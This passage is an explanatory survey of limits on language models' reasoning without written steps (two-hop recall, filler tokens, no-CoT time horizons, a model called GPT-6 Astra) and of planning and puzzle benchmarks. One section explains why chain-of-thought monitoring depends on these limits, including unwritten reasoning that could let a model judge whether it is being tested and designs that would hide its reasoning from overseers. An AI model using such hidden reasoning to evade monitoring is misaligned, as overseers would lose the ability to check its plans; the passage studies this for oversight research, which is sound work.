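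In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) used invented facts so that the models could not have already memorized the answers. They taught GPT-4o and three smaller models that, for example, Russ is married to Hay and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models learned the facts and could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the birthplace of Russ's spouse immediately.

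The order of the layers doesn't seem to fully explain this. A forward pass does have to retrieve "Hay" before it reaches the layers that store Hay's birthplace, but if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and accuracy would be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also trained a Llama model to store the first fact of each pair in earlier layers than the second, and it still failed.

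The same models could, however, combine two invented facts that had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could also often combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, a model that had learned that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. Chance-level accuracy on invented facts from separate documents therefore doesn't prove that the models' design prevents them from making two hops.

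Answering two-hop questions without writing steps down seems to need a lot of training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, correctly answered about half of two-hop birth-year questions, while most other models scored close to chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text to the prompt removed most of the larger models' advantage.

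### Two, three and four hops

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested much larger models on chains of real facts. For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, he chose facts that rarely appear together and questions with many possible answers, so that guessing would score below 5%. One three-hop question goes from Alexander Pushkin's age at death (37) to the 37th US state to join the union (Nebraska) to that state's flower (goldenrod).

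| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model was at or near chance. The 50% horizon for these questions rose from below two hops for GPT-4, released in 2023, to between two and three for Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. Gemini's scores are less certain than the other models' because Google doesn't let users turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt had to start the answer for it and count any response with reasoning as wrong.

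This progress refuted Leo Gao's January 2023 forecast that models would still struggle to combine facts without written steps by 2026. His test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 got it right in all 128 attempts. A harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, so lead). Gemini answered it correctly 80% of the time and Opus 4.5 never did.

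A lack of layers can't explain these failures. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and got more than 75% right on four hops. The network was deep enough for four lookups, but had trouble when it had to recall the facts from its weights. Difficulty also varied among questions with the same number of hops, and Opus 4's two-hop accuracy rose from 31% to 52% when the facts were better known.

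### Filler tokens

The table's scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler, which is meaningless text between the question and the answer. Greenblatt used the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without it, Gemini's accuracy fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions.

In 2023, researchers found that rows of filler dots did not help commercial models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* tested 13 newer models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic expressions, with and without the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The prompt began with ten solved examples. Each expression contained five to seven nested operations on numbers between −99 and 99. A smaller example, ((1 + 3) − (15 mod 7)) × 2, has four operations but a reasoning depth of three, because a solver can work out the two inner brackets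 at the same time.

| Model | Nested arithmetic | With filler | Four-digit products | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9% | 16.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

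Qwen3.5 was almost perfect at multiplication but poor at nested arithmetic, so neither score measures a model's general depth. The scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 may also be too high. Their developer doesn't let users write the start of the answer, so the researchers could only discard responses that contained working, which may have left the easier problems. This problem was worst for Claude Opus 4.6, whose arithmetic score appeared to rise from 61.7% to 91.7% with filler, although about 90% of its responses contained working.

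Filler can help because, like the pause tokens in the previous section, it gives the network more positions at which to calculate. Suppose a model has 96 layers and the prompt ends with a hundred dots. The model processes the dots in parallel, and in layer 40 the answer's position can use only what the dots' positions had computed by layer 39. The longest chain of calculation from question to answer is therefore still 96 layers long.

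When a model writes down a step, the result is fed back into its first layer. Filler dots can't carry a result because they are the same for every question. This is why models in He and colleagues' permutation experiments fell to chance accuracy when filler replaced their written results.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what happens at the filler positions in two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. On small systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order, from early layers to late ones, as they did at the answer's position without filler. When the model wrote out its steps, each value instead appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to give a single pass more room to compute, which can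 help even on a serial problem if the chain is short enough for the model's layers to work through.

The models also used what was stored at those positions. For sums such as Mozart's age at death plus 93, Brauer and colleagues replaced the state at the dots with the state from a question about a different person. In 13% of cases, the model gave the other question's answer.

Extra computation doesn't explain every gain from filler, however. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports that filler raised another model, Qwen3-235B, from 57.3% to 60.9% on multiplication when the prompt had no solved examples. The gain was almost the same when the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to the question, so those positions can't have been processing it. But in one set-up, using lists of animals as filler reduced Qwen3.5's multiplication accuracy from 90.6%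 to zero, because the model stopped giving short answers.

### The trend up to GPT-5.5

Difficulty measured in hops or digits is hard to compare across tasks, so Ward, Gould and Woodruff used human working time as a common scale in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, without written reasoning on 43 collections of problems in maths, coding and other subjects. For each model they estimated a time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model has a 50% chance of solving.

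Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and the horizon had doubled every 373 days since 2019 (95% confidence interval: 167 to 691 days). Earlier research had found a doubling time of 182 days for software tasks with written reasoning. At these rates, two years of progress multiplies the horizon by about 4 without written reasoning and by about 16 with it. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but Ward and colleagues say the two trends separated after GPT-4, when most improvement began to come from written reasoning.

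Three minutes of human work can't be converted directly into a number of dependent steps, because people do many things one after another that a network can do in parallel, and some of the questions test recall. Ward and colleagues also measured difficulty by the fewest tokens o3-mini needed for a correct answer. On that scale, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens. A model answering in a few tokens can't do as much serial work as 1,500 forward passes, so on many of these problems o3-mini's chain must have been much longer than the problem required.

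### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, broke this slow trend. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ran it on the same problems and put its horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. The UK AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on maths alone. On the earlier trend, the horizon would have reached only about 7 minutes by 2028. The rise from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 took roughly five months, compared with about two and a half to four years at the old rate.

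The estimate is imprecise because Astra solved nearly everything in the collection. It also depends on an assumption that Astra would fail at very long tasks, which lowers the estimate. One reader challenged this assumption in the comments on *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Someone defended the assumption in a reply, pointing out that Astra still did badly on Sudoku and KenKen, a similar number puzzle.

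The gains were large on tasks that need serial reasoning, including chains of lookups. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on a handful of multi-hop questions, chosen because Sol was bad at them. Astra was good at some, middling at others and bad at the rest. OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition maths "entirely in its head".

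A change in design may explain part of the improvement. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms AI safety experts* (2026) repeats a report that Astra uses recurrent depth, in which a model runs the same layers several times for each token, so that 60 layers run twice have the depth of 120. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) think it possible that OpenAI's models just before Astra were shallower than GPT-4, which would make Astra two or three times as deep as those models. Outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from depth and how much from training.

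The forward-pass prediction has held in that every model tested so far gets worse as problems need more unwritten steps, and written reasoning still extends what models can do. The theorem also applies to models with a fixed number of loops, since these only add a fixed number of layers. But it did not predict the failures at two or three hops. Those came well below the depth that the layers allow, so better training could raise the measured ceiling without changing the architecture. The ceiling rose slowly for several years, and then a single release raised it by as much as several years of earlier progress had.

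### Why overseers care about this limit

A model that can't do long serial work in one pass has to do it in text, where a person or another program can read it. Developers rely on this when they monitor chains of thought for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes of unwritten reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test. They thought three minutes was probably too little for complex long-term plans, and they thought 25 minutes, which they had expected by 2030, would allow much more.

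*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* describes a small experiment in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.5 to answer "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. The model did so in 33.5% of such cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and its other multiplications were as accurate as before. Nothing in the filler showed that it was checking for odd products. Because the model was following instructions, this is evidence that it can compute without writing the steps down, not that it intends to deceive.

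Researchers can monitor a model through its internal states as well as its text. Brauer and colleagues used another language model to interpret the output of the logit lens, and recovered intermediate values from the internal states at filler positions in 82% to 94% of cases. This method requires access to the network's internals, and their tasks had clear intermediate values.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed measuring the longest chain of computation between one readable point and the next. Sheffield and colleagues' version counts operations that each take two numbers as input. For a standard transformer, it is roughly

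L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d is how many numbers represent each token, S is the length of the text, and the logarithms are rounded up. The logarithms are there because adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n rounds. With 100 layers, a d of 16,384 and about a million tokens of text, the depth is 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling d adds only 400, and doubling the length of the text adds 100, while doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight model with written reasoning above 17,000, and little growth over recent years.

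The measure treats a chain of thought as readable even if later training has made it hard to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its earlier models but said that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Some experimental designs would remove the limit by passing the network's internal state, rather than a word, from one step to the next. A model could then do long serial work without writing any of it down. If the example model above took a thousand steps this way, its unreadable depth would be 9.3 million instead of 9,300.

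## Planning benchmarks

Kambhampati and colleagues claimed that language models cannot plan. Planning takes more than carrying out a long calculation, because the planner must also choose each step, and a bad early choice can make the goal impossible to reach. Most of the evidence for the claim came from a puzzle about stacking blocks.

### Moving blocks around a table

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a set of actions, with rules about what each action requires and what it changes. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. In Blocksworld, a standard task in AI research, a robot hand moves blocks around a table, one at a time. It has four actions:

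| Action | Requires | Result | Misleading name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; hand is empty | Hand holds X | Attack X |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is on the table; hand is empty | Succumb X |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; hand is empty | Hand holds X | Feast X from Y |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; hand is empty | Overcome X from Y |

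(The last column comes from a disguised version of the task, described below.)

Suppose a blue block stands on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. This plan works:

1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Put down blue.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

The order of the steps matters. The hand can't start by picking up the orange block because the blue one is on top of it, and it can't skip step 2 because it can hold only one block. A program can check any plan by going through the actions in order, testing whether the current state meets each action's requirements and updating the state, then comparing the final state with the goal. Several of the studies below used a standard checker called VAL. Any plan that works counts as correct, even if it contains unnecessary moves.

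*PlanBench* includes 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, whose shortest solutions take 2 to 16 steps. With one solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of them. GPT-4 also often failed to track the blocks when it didn't have to choose the actions. In a test that listed the actions and asked for the resulting state, it answered correctly only 31.8% of the time.

People find these problems much easier than language models do. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan. GPT-4 still did far better than GPT-3, which had solved 1% of the problems, and GPT-3.5, which had solved about 6%. Showing GPT-4 an example with the state written out before and after every action hardly helped.

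### Changing all the names

Much has been written about stacking blocks, so a model might produce a correct plan by imitating text it has seen. To test this, the researchers created obfuscated versions of the problems, which change all the names but keep the rules. One version uses misleading words: picking up becomes "attack", an empty hand becomes "harmony", and a block on top of another "craves" it. If the blue block is object b and the orange block is object c, the plan above becomes "feast b from c, succumb b, attack c, overcome c from b". A second version replaces the names with random strings of letters and digits.

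Classical planners, search programs built for such tasks, treat all these versions as the same problem. Drew McDermott introduced disguised tasks to the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing programs worked in any domain.

Without a solved example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 original problems, one of those with misleading names, and none of those with random strings. It did best on the misleading version with the example that tracked the state, solving 9%. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports a later test in which GPT-4 still solved only about 10%, even though the prompt explained how to translate the misleading words back into blocks.

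The group tested people only on the original version, so it is unclear how much worse they would do on the disguised one. Most people would probably take longer and make more mistakes, but a careful person with the translation key could rename everything and then solve an ordinary Blocksworld problem. GPT-4 translated well and could solve a third of ordinary problems, yet it mostly failed when it had to translate a problem and then solve it.

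### Retrieval or planning?

Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval", the same idea that Stechly and colleagues applied to self-checking. Unlike a database, which returns exactly what was stored in it, a model combines pieces of its training text, so its output can be new but isn't guaranteed to be correct.

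Kambhampati compares this to a job interview in which the candidate is asked why manhole covers are round. When the question was new, it may have revealed something about a candidate's reasoning. Now a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and language models have been trained on far more of those lists than any person has read.

He also separates knowledge about planning from the ability to assemble a plan that works. A model that has read about weddings can list what a couple needs to arrange. But nobody checks such a list action by action, so it can look like a good plan even if one step makes a later one impossible. In Blocksworld problems, by contrast, the prompt supplies all the necessary knowledge and the model only has to put the actions in a workable order.

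Obfuscation is a reasonable test of this theory, since it hides the familiar text that a model might retrieve but leaves the logic intact. Another part of the argument is harder to test. Kambhampati said that training on planning problems might improve a model's plans, but that this would only turn planning into retrieval from memory and would not prove that models can plan. By then, his group had trained GPT-3 on 1,000 solved Blocksworld problems and raised its score to about 20%, which they described as a limited effect.

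A fair test of planning is whether a model solves new problems whose names it has never seen. Kambhampati's group used this test themselves and found strong evidence against GPT-4. Counting every skill learned in training as retrieval is less fair, because then no result could show that a trained model plans.

### The same tests with o1

Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested o1-preview, an early version of o1, within about a week of its release in September 2024. These are the results on the 600 problems, without a solved example in the prompt:

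| Model | Original | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% | not tested |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

The last column is the most informative because the researchers created new random strings for this test, so o1 can't have seen the disguised problems in its training data. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in Logistics, a task about delivering packages by truck and plane. o1-preview solved 94% of the ordinary problems and 52% of the disguised ones.

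The accuracy of o1-preview fell sharply on longer plans. It solved 23.6% of 110 ordinary Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest plans had 20 to 40 steps. The problems it solved mostly needed fewer than 28 steps.

A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop. Even if all the small problems had needed only 2 steps and all the large ones 40, a model that solved 97.8% of the small ones would have solved about 64% of the large ones (0.978²⁰). Either each step became harder as the number of blocks grew, or something cut the reasoning short. Valmeekam and colleagues noticed that the number of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, and suspected that OpenAI had capped it. If so, part of the failure came from a limit that OpenAI could raise.

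The improvement was expensive. o1-preview cost $42.12 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and averaged 40 seconds per ordinary problem. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each, at almost no cost.

The group responded by calling o1 an approximate reasoner and a "Large Reasoning Model", fundamentally different from its predecessors, while still describing ordinary language models as approximate retrievers. They guessed that o1 had learned to choose useful reasoning steps through reinforcement learning, and that it might also try several continuations before selecting one.

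They conceded that o1 had made progress on the test they had designed, but the original claim could still hold for "autoregressive" models, provided that o1 is not one of them. That defence became much weaker in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, which generates one token after another like GPT-4, with no separate search program. If R1 can plan, then being autoregressive does not stop a model from planning, and the relevant difference is in training.

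### Competing with classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) made the most thorough comparison so far in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They first published results in November 2025 and later added newer models. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, for a total of 360. Using new tasks reduced the risk that models had seen the answers.

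Each model got the rules and the task in PDDL, the formal language that classical planners use, along with examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. They included LAMA, a common baseline, and Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's track for finding any valid plan.

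GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20, DeepSeek's R1 solved 157 and GPT-5 solved 205, one more than LAMA. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for Scorpion Maidu. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain, with scores on obfuscated tasks in brackets. Obfuscation doesn't affect the classical planner.

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
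|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 (12) | 34 (31) |
| Childsnack (make sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 38 (33) | 44 (40) |
| Floortile (paint a pattern on a floor) | 21 | 10 (3) | 25 (18) |
| Miconic (carry passengers in a lift) | 45 | 35 (28) | 36 (35) |
| Rovers (collect samples and send back data) | 31 | 14 (10) | 16 (15) |
| Sokoban (push boxes to marked squares) | 22 | 15 (7) | 15 (14) |
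| Spanner (collect spanners and tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 (38) | 45 (44) |
| Transport (deliver packages by road) | 33 | 27 (21) | 30 (34) |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 (152) | 245 (231) |

These tasks were much larger than PlanBench's. Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks instead of five, and LAMA's longest Blocksworld plan had 1,194 steps. Corrêa and colleagues don't say whether any model solved the largest Blocksworld task, but GPT-5 found a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a Miconic task. If each action had a 1% chance of an error that ruins the plan, a plan of that length would succeed about three times in 100 million.

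The result refutes the claim that language models can't plan by themselves, but it doesn't show that Gemini is the better planner overall. Its lead of 11 tasks comes entirely from Childsnack and Spanner, where it solved 36 more than Scorpion Maidu. In the other six domains, it solved 156 tasks to Scorpion Maidu's 181. A different choice of domains could easily have put Scorpion Maidu ahead.

As with the multiplication tests, outsiders can't rule out that GPT-5 and Gemini used hidden tools. But such tools again can't explain the whole improvement, because R1, an open-weight model whose published design has no hidden planner, solved about eight times as many tasks as GPT-4.1.

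### What obfuscation still changes

Every reasoning model solved fewer tasks when the names were obfuscated. GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer and R1 about two fifths fewer, so both relied partly on the meaning of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, down from 245. It wrote much more on the obfuscated tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so it might have done better with a higher limit.

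A task can still be recognisable after its names are removed. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised disguised versions of Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from the rules alone, but never the other four domains. A model that identifies a disguised task as Sokoban can use whatever it has learned about Sokoban.

Gemini lost seven tasks in the four domains it recognised and seven in the four it did not. If recognition explained its success, it should have lost far more in the second group. Recognition may still have helped with some tasks, and the two groups differ in difficulty. But Gemini could follow unfamiliar rules with meaningless names for long enough to reach a goal, which counts as planning by the standard Kambhampati's group had set for GPT-4.

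### Long plans and hard choices

A long plan doesn't necessarily require difficult decisions. Anyone can solve a Blocksworld problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required towers from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and no search. Gemini often used this method, according to Corrêa and colleagues. A lift can likewise carry passengers one at a time. Success on these tasks shows that a model can keep track of a changing state for hundreds of steps, which GPT-4 could not do for five blocks, but it is weak evidence that the model can search among many possible plans.

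Sokoban is a better test of search than Blocksworld or Logistics, for which there are fast methods of finding a valid plan. In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner is stuck for good. Deciding whether a puzzle has a solution is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. In general, no known method avoids searching an enormous number of positions as the puzzles grow.

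In 2024, o1-preview solved 12.7% of 55 small Sokoban puzzles with up to four boxes, and Llama 3.1 405B solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 each solved a third of Corrêa and colleagues' puzzles, which had as many as 78 boxes. The classical planner Scorpion Maidu did better but still solved slightly less than half, so the difficulty isn't specific to language models.

Rovers is a clearer weakness for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 16 tasks while LAMA solved 34. Plan length can't be the whole explanation, because Miconic plans can be even longer and Gemini solved 36 Miconic tasks. Rovers tasks involve up to 29 vehicles that have to visit locations, collect samples, take images and transmit data, and a model may struggle to keep track of all this. Corrêa and colleagues did not test that explanation.

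Such differences also make the phrase "the ability to plan" less useful than it sounds. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) breaks planning into eight subtasks, such as predicting the next state and judging whether an action is possible, and argues that models have two distinct planning abilities.

### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. Finding a shortest plan is often much harder, and they say classical planners still have a decisive advantage there.

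Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, report more encouraging results for Gemini 3 Pro. They work at Google DeepMind, which develops the model. In their main Blocksworld tests, the model had to take certain target blocks out of different towers and stack them in a given order, with the bottom one already on the table. The length of the shortest plan is

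2 × (the number of blocks on top of all the targets) + 2 × (the number of targets − 1).

Removing each obstructing block takes two actions, and so does moving each target except the one at the base of the new tower. For three targets with 4, 5 and 6 blocks on top of them, the shortest plan has 2 × 15 + 2 × 2 = 34 actions.

Gemini found shortest plans for some tasks with over 100 target blocks, whereas LAMA began to fail at around 25. A second classical planner, which guarantees a shortest plan whenever it finishes, solved none of the tasks. But Bohnet and colleagues stopped the classical planners after 60 seconds, while Corrêa and colleagues allowed theirs 30 minutes.

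The tasks also suited a language model because no two targets shared a tower, so the obvious plan was the shortest one and the model didn't need to compare alternatives. In a harder version with two targets per tower, Gemini found valid plans for about 58% of tasks, but only 10% of its answers were shortest plans. Its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than the shortest ones.

Even in the easier version, only 21% of tasks received a shortest plan, although about 58% again received a valid one. This is hard to reconcile with the claim in the paper's summary that models follow the theoretical optimum with "near-perfect precision". The experiment shows that Gemini can produce very long plans without a wasted move, but not that it reliably finds the shortest plan.

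### Cost and guarantees

The classical planners in Corrêa and colleagues' tests used one processor core each and usually finished within seconds when they succeeded. R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialised chips. Language models have become much better at planning since 2024, but they still use far more energy and time than a classical planner to solve the same task. The sceptics' complaint about efficiency therefore still holds for tasks already described in a formal language.

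One complaint about language models is that they don't guarantee that a plan they return will work, or that they will find a plan when one exists.

A checker solves the problem of invalid plans. In the set-up Kambhampati and colleagues recommend, the model generates plans, and reliable outside programs accept them or report their errors. Valmeekam and colleagues tried this with o1-preview on the 110 larger Blocksworld problems. Within seven rounds of feedback, the share of problems solved rose from 23.6% to 98.2%, and every accepted plan was certain to work, while the cost rose from $52 to $139. On Sokoban, the share of puzzles solved rose from 12.7% to 43.6%.

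But a checker can't guarantee that the model will find a plan, nor can it prove that no plan exists. A company might need such a proof to show that no sequence of actions lets an attacker into its network. When the researchers gave o1-preview 100 small Blocksworld problems with impossible goals, it identified only 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54. On disguised problems, it identified 16 of 100 impossible ones and wrongly called 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. Corrêa and colleagues counted only valid plans, so their results don't show whether newer models are better at recognizing impossible problems.

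Kambhampati's group has since shifted its criticism from the plans to the written reasoning that precedes them, as in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025). But a plan can pass VAL even if that text doesn't describe how the model arrived at it. The 2024 claim that models could not produce working plans by themselves has failed as a statement about all autoregressive language models.

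### Combining a model with a planner

The group's practical advice has aged better than its slogan. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system in which a language model translates an ordinary description of a problem into PDDL, corrects the translation, and passes it to a classical planner. In a later update, they compared this system with newer models working alone on four PlanBench tests:

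| Test | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (deliveries and stacking) | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Logistics | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised Logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |

The planner made a very large difference to GPT-5.4 and almost none to Gemini 3 Flash, which was already close to perfect. Gemini scored 97% on disguised Blocksworld. On the version with misleading names, GPT-4 scored less than 1% and o1-preview scored 53%, although the test conditions were not identical.

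On its own, GPT-5.4 averaged 28% across the four tests, while GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 77%. This seems more likely to reflect a difference in settings, such as how long each model reasoned, than a real loss of ability.

The grading is also less reliable than in Corrêa and colleagues' study. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini compare each plan with a reference answer. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores on these tests varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the gap between GPT-5.4 and Gemini, but the error was avoidable, because a simple program can check every plan.

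Reference answers can cause larger errors in planning tests that have no formal rules. On one trip-planning test, o1-preview had scored 4%, and GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% in the newer study. La Malfa and colleagues found that the reference answers counted a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only in the city of departure. The test may therefore have marked some sensible plans as wrong.

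## Puzzles and word problems of adjustable difficulty

Planning tests often mix problems that differ in several ways, so it is hard to tell whether depth caused a failure. Some researchers instead use a single type of task, make it longer or deeper one step at a time, and plot how accuracy falls.

### Proofs and word problems

In 2022, Abulhair Saparov and He He tested language models on logic proofs about invented categories, so the models couldn't rely on facts they already knew. In an example from a later dataset that Saparov worked on, everyone who is "inesam" is also "appddi" and "imuack". Everyone who is "appddi" is "moeodf", and everyone who is "imuack" is "detmi". Fae is inesam, and the model has to prove that Fae is detmi. It could validly start by concluding that Fae is appddi, but that wouldn't help it reach detmi.

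*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models were good at single deductions but failed at whole proofs once there were several valid steps to choose from. The paper, which Saparov co-authored, repeats the test on newer models and is discussed below.

Two years later, *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2024) turned questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. Models' accuracy fell when only the numbers changed, and fell further as the researchers added clauses that the solution needed. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't affect the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. In one problem about how many kiwis someone picked over three days, some models subtracted the five kiwis described as smaller than average.

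The largest drops came from irrelevant clauses, which, unlike necessary ones, add no steps to the solution. These drops therefore show that models were easily distracted, which is a different weakness from limited depth. Aravindan and Kejriwal's results show that the original problems have also become too easy to reveal a ceiling in leading models.

### Apple's four puzzles

In the best-known study of this kind, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, tested reasoning models on four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding or jumping forward. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may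 be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. Blocks World is a version of the block-stacking task from the previous section.

| Puzzle | Length of shortest solution for size N | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 moves | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 checkers of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | no simple formula | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
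| Blocks World | roughly proportional to N | by 30 blocks |

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and DeepSeek's R1 with the ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and a single illegal move counted as failure.

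Shojaee and colleagues describe three regimes of puzzle difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better, with fewer tokens. On medium ones, reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored about zero, even when the researchers gave the ordinary models as many total tokens as the reasoning models, spread over many attempts.

Claude's written reasoning also varied with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, it often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it found the correct solution only after many wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck with an early mistake.

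The most surprising finding was that models began to write shorter reasoning as the puzzles neared the point of collapse, although most were far below their token limit. Until then, they had written more as the puzzles got harder. The decline was strongest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how much models can gain from longer reasoning.

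Training may explain why the models' reasoning gets shorter. Under a method like DeepSeek's, a model that never solves puzzles above a certain size never gets a reward for working longer on them. This would shorten its reasoning on those puzzles even if there were no limit on what longer reasoning could achieve, and different training could change that.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the collapse came from the experiment's design. Lawsen credited the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing and corrected a mistake in the first version's token calculations.

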